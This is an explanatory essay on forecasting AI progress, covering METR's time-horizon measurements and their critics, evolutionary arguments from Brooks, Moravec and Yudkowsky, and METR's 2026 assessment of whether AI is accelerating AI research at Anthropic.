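METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do, judged by how long they take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the tasks to models. Models succeed less often at longer tasks. A model's "50% time horizon" is the time people take to do tasks at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

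AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This means the model would fail at half of the tasks that take a person that long. The figure isn't how long the model itself works, or the length of job it can be relied on to do.

In METR's table of January 2026, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released 29 months later, doubling about every five months. METR later corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it warned that its tasks couldn't give reliable estimates above 16 hours. The leading models had just reached that limit, so these tasks can't show whether they have begun to improve faster.

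The horizon also doesn't show where a model falls in the human range. A task can take 16 hours because it needs rare skill or because it involves a lot of routine work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for treating a measure of software tasks as a sign that models will soon replace a large share of office workers.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none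 of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the entrepreneur and writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's graph with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam argues that automatically marked tests leave out the complications of real work.

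This seriously challenges the forecasts, because it concerns work that people actually want done. But four months is a short period, and staff may give harder jobs to a better model, which would hold down its success rate even as it improved. Naam also had almost no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures.

Whether AI has crossed the human range depends on the task. The same models can be better than nearly every mathematician at solving a well-defined problem and worse than an ordinary researcher at deciding what is worth testing.

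### Mathematics before hands

Brooks expected reasoning to come after perception and movement, because evolution took so much longer over those. AI did not develop in that order.

In late November 2026, *AI #196*, an issue of the weekly newsletter thezvi, reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Their proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. This is a commentator's account, and it doesn't establish how Claude and Alpöge divided the work. Even without it, the Tier 4 result puts models among expert mathematicians.

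Robots are well behind. One of the better results of the same month came from Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, which sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, a job that a new employee could learn in a morning. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives its success rate as 96%. That is an advance, because the robot was in a factory rather than a laboratory, but it still means one failure in every 25 attempts. At ten parts a minute, the robot would fail every two and a half minutes.

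Brooks was partly right. Programs could label photographs about as well as a trained person by 2015, long before any program could do research mathematics, so part of perception did come before general reasoning. Driverless taxis, which have to see and move, already carry passengers in several cities. He was most clearly wrong about the need for a body, since language models learned to reason from text without first having to survive in a changing world.

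Brooks could reply that the models learned from text written by people with bodies, so they relied on the results of a process that followed the order he described. That may well be true, but his forecast was still wrong, because engineers were able to use those results without repeating the process.

Moravec's predictions had mixed success. He expected lizard-like, mouse-like and monkey-like robots to come before a machine that could reason like a person, and he was wrong about that order too. But the contrast between AI's performance at mathematics and at sorting parts is what we should expect if he was right that people are bad at abstract thought.

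In 2013, Yudkowsky said that if AI took a long time to advance past the level of *Homo erectus*, the explanation would be that engineers had built nothing like a hominin's brain. This partly fits language models, which learned by predicting text and have very uneven abilities. But the same explanation can be used whenever progress doesn't follow evolution's pattern, so almost no evidence from systems that aren't built like brains could count against his argument.

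Another of his remarks from 2013 has turned out to be more useful. He wrote that an AI with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* might still be exceptionally good at programming. In that case it might be able to improve itself to the level of *Homo sapiens*, even though a real *Homo erectus* could not have.

This limits what we can infer from the robots. If engineers complete evolution's steps in a different order, a slow final stage could be handling objects, with most of the intellectual work already done. AI research requires very little handling of objects. A shortage of capable robots would slow the building of chip factories and data centres, but it wouldn't prevent rapid improvement in software.

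### When one component was missing

If the evolutionary argument is right, progress should be rapid when the last few components are added, because they complete a system that already has the rest. Some events in AI look like this.

The best known is AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet competition for labelling photographs in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that every other team from 2010 to 2012 mislabelled at least 25% of the images, while AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. The five untrained people in AI Impacts' test had a median error rate of 19%, so a single new design took machines from clearly worse than an ordinary person to slightly better.

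Even so, AI Impacts found that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. That trend is hard to establish from only two years of data, and a jump of several years would still be large. The new component was a big step within the human range, but it took another three years of work to match the trained annotator.

The acceleration of 2024 is a second candidate. It came at about the time companies began training models to reason at length before they answer. If that training was the cause, the missing component sped up progress without a sudden jump in the level of ability. Hanson drew the same distinction in 1998 when he argued with Yudkowsky about the Cro-Magnons.

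*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* predicts a rush of this first kind, in which abilities rise sharply near Einstein's level even if AI does nothing to improve AI. One reader replied that the threshold must then be above the level of any existing system, because otherwise ordinary training would already have carried models far past it. Since then, models have reached expert level in mathematics, and Epoch's index has risen by 15 to 19 points a year. So either the threshold is higher still, or it doesn't exist, or it applies to an ability that these models lack, such as Einstein's sense of which problem to work on. The prediction would be easier to test if the paper specified the level at which the rush should start.

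### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Progress could also be fast if each generation of AI helps to build the next. This could happen even if the last steps are not easy. It has no precedent in evolution, because no hominin could redesign its own brain.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was the first to let outsiders study the question from inside the company. Its earlier evidence, in a February 2026 report on risk, had been poor. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and concluded that the data didn't adequately support the report's conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely worded questions, and METR had already found that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work.

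METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal test scores and data on how the company trains its models, and interviewing its researchers. It reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Rodriguez summarises the findings in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the feedback described above). Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), at least on abilities that are easy to measure. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

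If the old rate of progress was 1 and the new rate is 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate. At the low end of METR's range, the same share would make AI's contribution only 0.24.

The main evidence for a change of pace is a graph of scores for all of Anthropic's models, including three that were better than anything the company had released. The line becomes about twice as steep in October 2025. METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation. It thought new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't have kept it going for so long.

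Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts METR's conclusion but notes that the public models alone could be read as a single step up at Claude Mythos, with no change of pace before or after it. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on the unreleased models.

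One company's rate of progress can also double without the frontier of AI moving faster, if that company started behind and was catching up. That would reconcile METR's finding with the steady rise in Epoch's index up to September. Fable 5.2's score in November fits better with an acceleration of the frontier itself, because by then Anthropic was ahead of its rivals.

Estimates based on how much code AI writes face a different objection. Kwa has modelled the problem, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. Suppose programming takes a share f of the time in a research project and AI makes it k times faster. If nothing else changes, the whole project becomes

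1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

times as fast. With f at one half and k at 8, that is 1.8 times. Even with instant programming it could never be more than twice as fast, because someone still has to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. METR's main estimate avoids this objection, since it starts from how good the models are and not from how much code anyone wrote.

The estimates have mostly risen. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that describes the model's tests, gave a figure of 1.5 or more. METR's figure six weeks later was about 2. The estimates are based on different methods, so the rise isn't itself a measurement of acceleration.

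Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it said it hadn't reached that point. METR's central estimate is right at that threshold, with a range that extends to both sides. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the self-improvement loop is under way and that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year off.

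That extrapolation assumes that improvements won't become much harder to find. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that in most fields they do. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Chip makers doubled the capacity of their chips every two years from 1971 to 2014, but they needed more people and money to do it because each researcher's contribution fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad also cites a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated the growth of world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

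AI shows some signs of the same pattern. Bogaart and her colleagues estimate that the rate at which the industry adds computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold each year since 2024. For most of that time, this growth produced only a steady rise on Epoch's index. Thorstad's argument would lead us to expect steady progress to require ever larger inputs, although the comparison is loose because the index's units are arbitrary.

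The dispute is over whether AI speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of each improvement. Suppose each generation of AI makes research s times faster, and the next improvement needs d times as much research as the last. Each generation then takes d/s times as long as the one before. If s is 1.5 and d is 1.2, the ratio is 0.8. Generations that begin at 12 months shrink to 9.6, then 7.7, and in theory an unlimited number of them would fit into five years. If d is 1.8, the ratio is 1.2, and the generations lengthen to 14.4 and then 17.3 months, even though AI speeds up research by the same factor.

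METR's result suggests that, at one company and on measurable tasks, AI's help has recently grown faster than the problems have become harder. METR found no sign of a bottleneck or of diminishing returns strong enough to stop the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outside readers can't judge how thoroughly METR looked for them or how long the acceleration might last.
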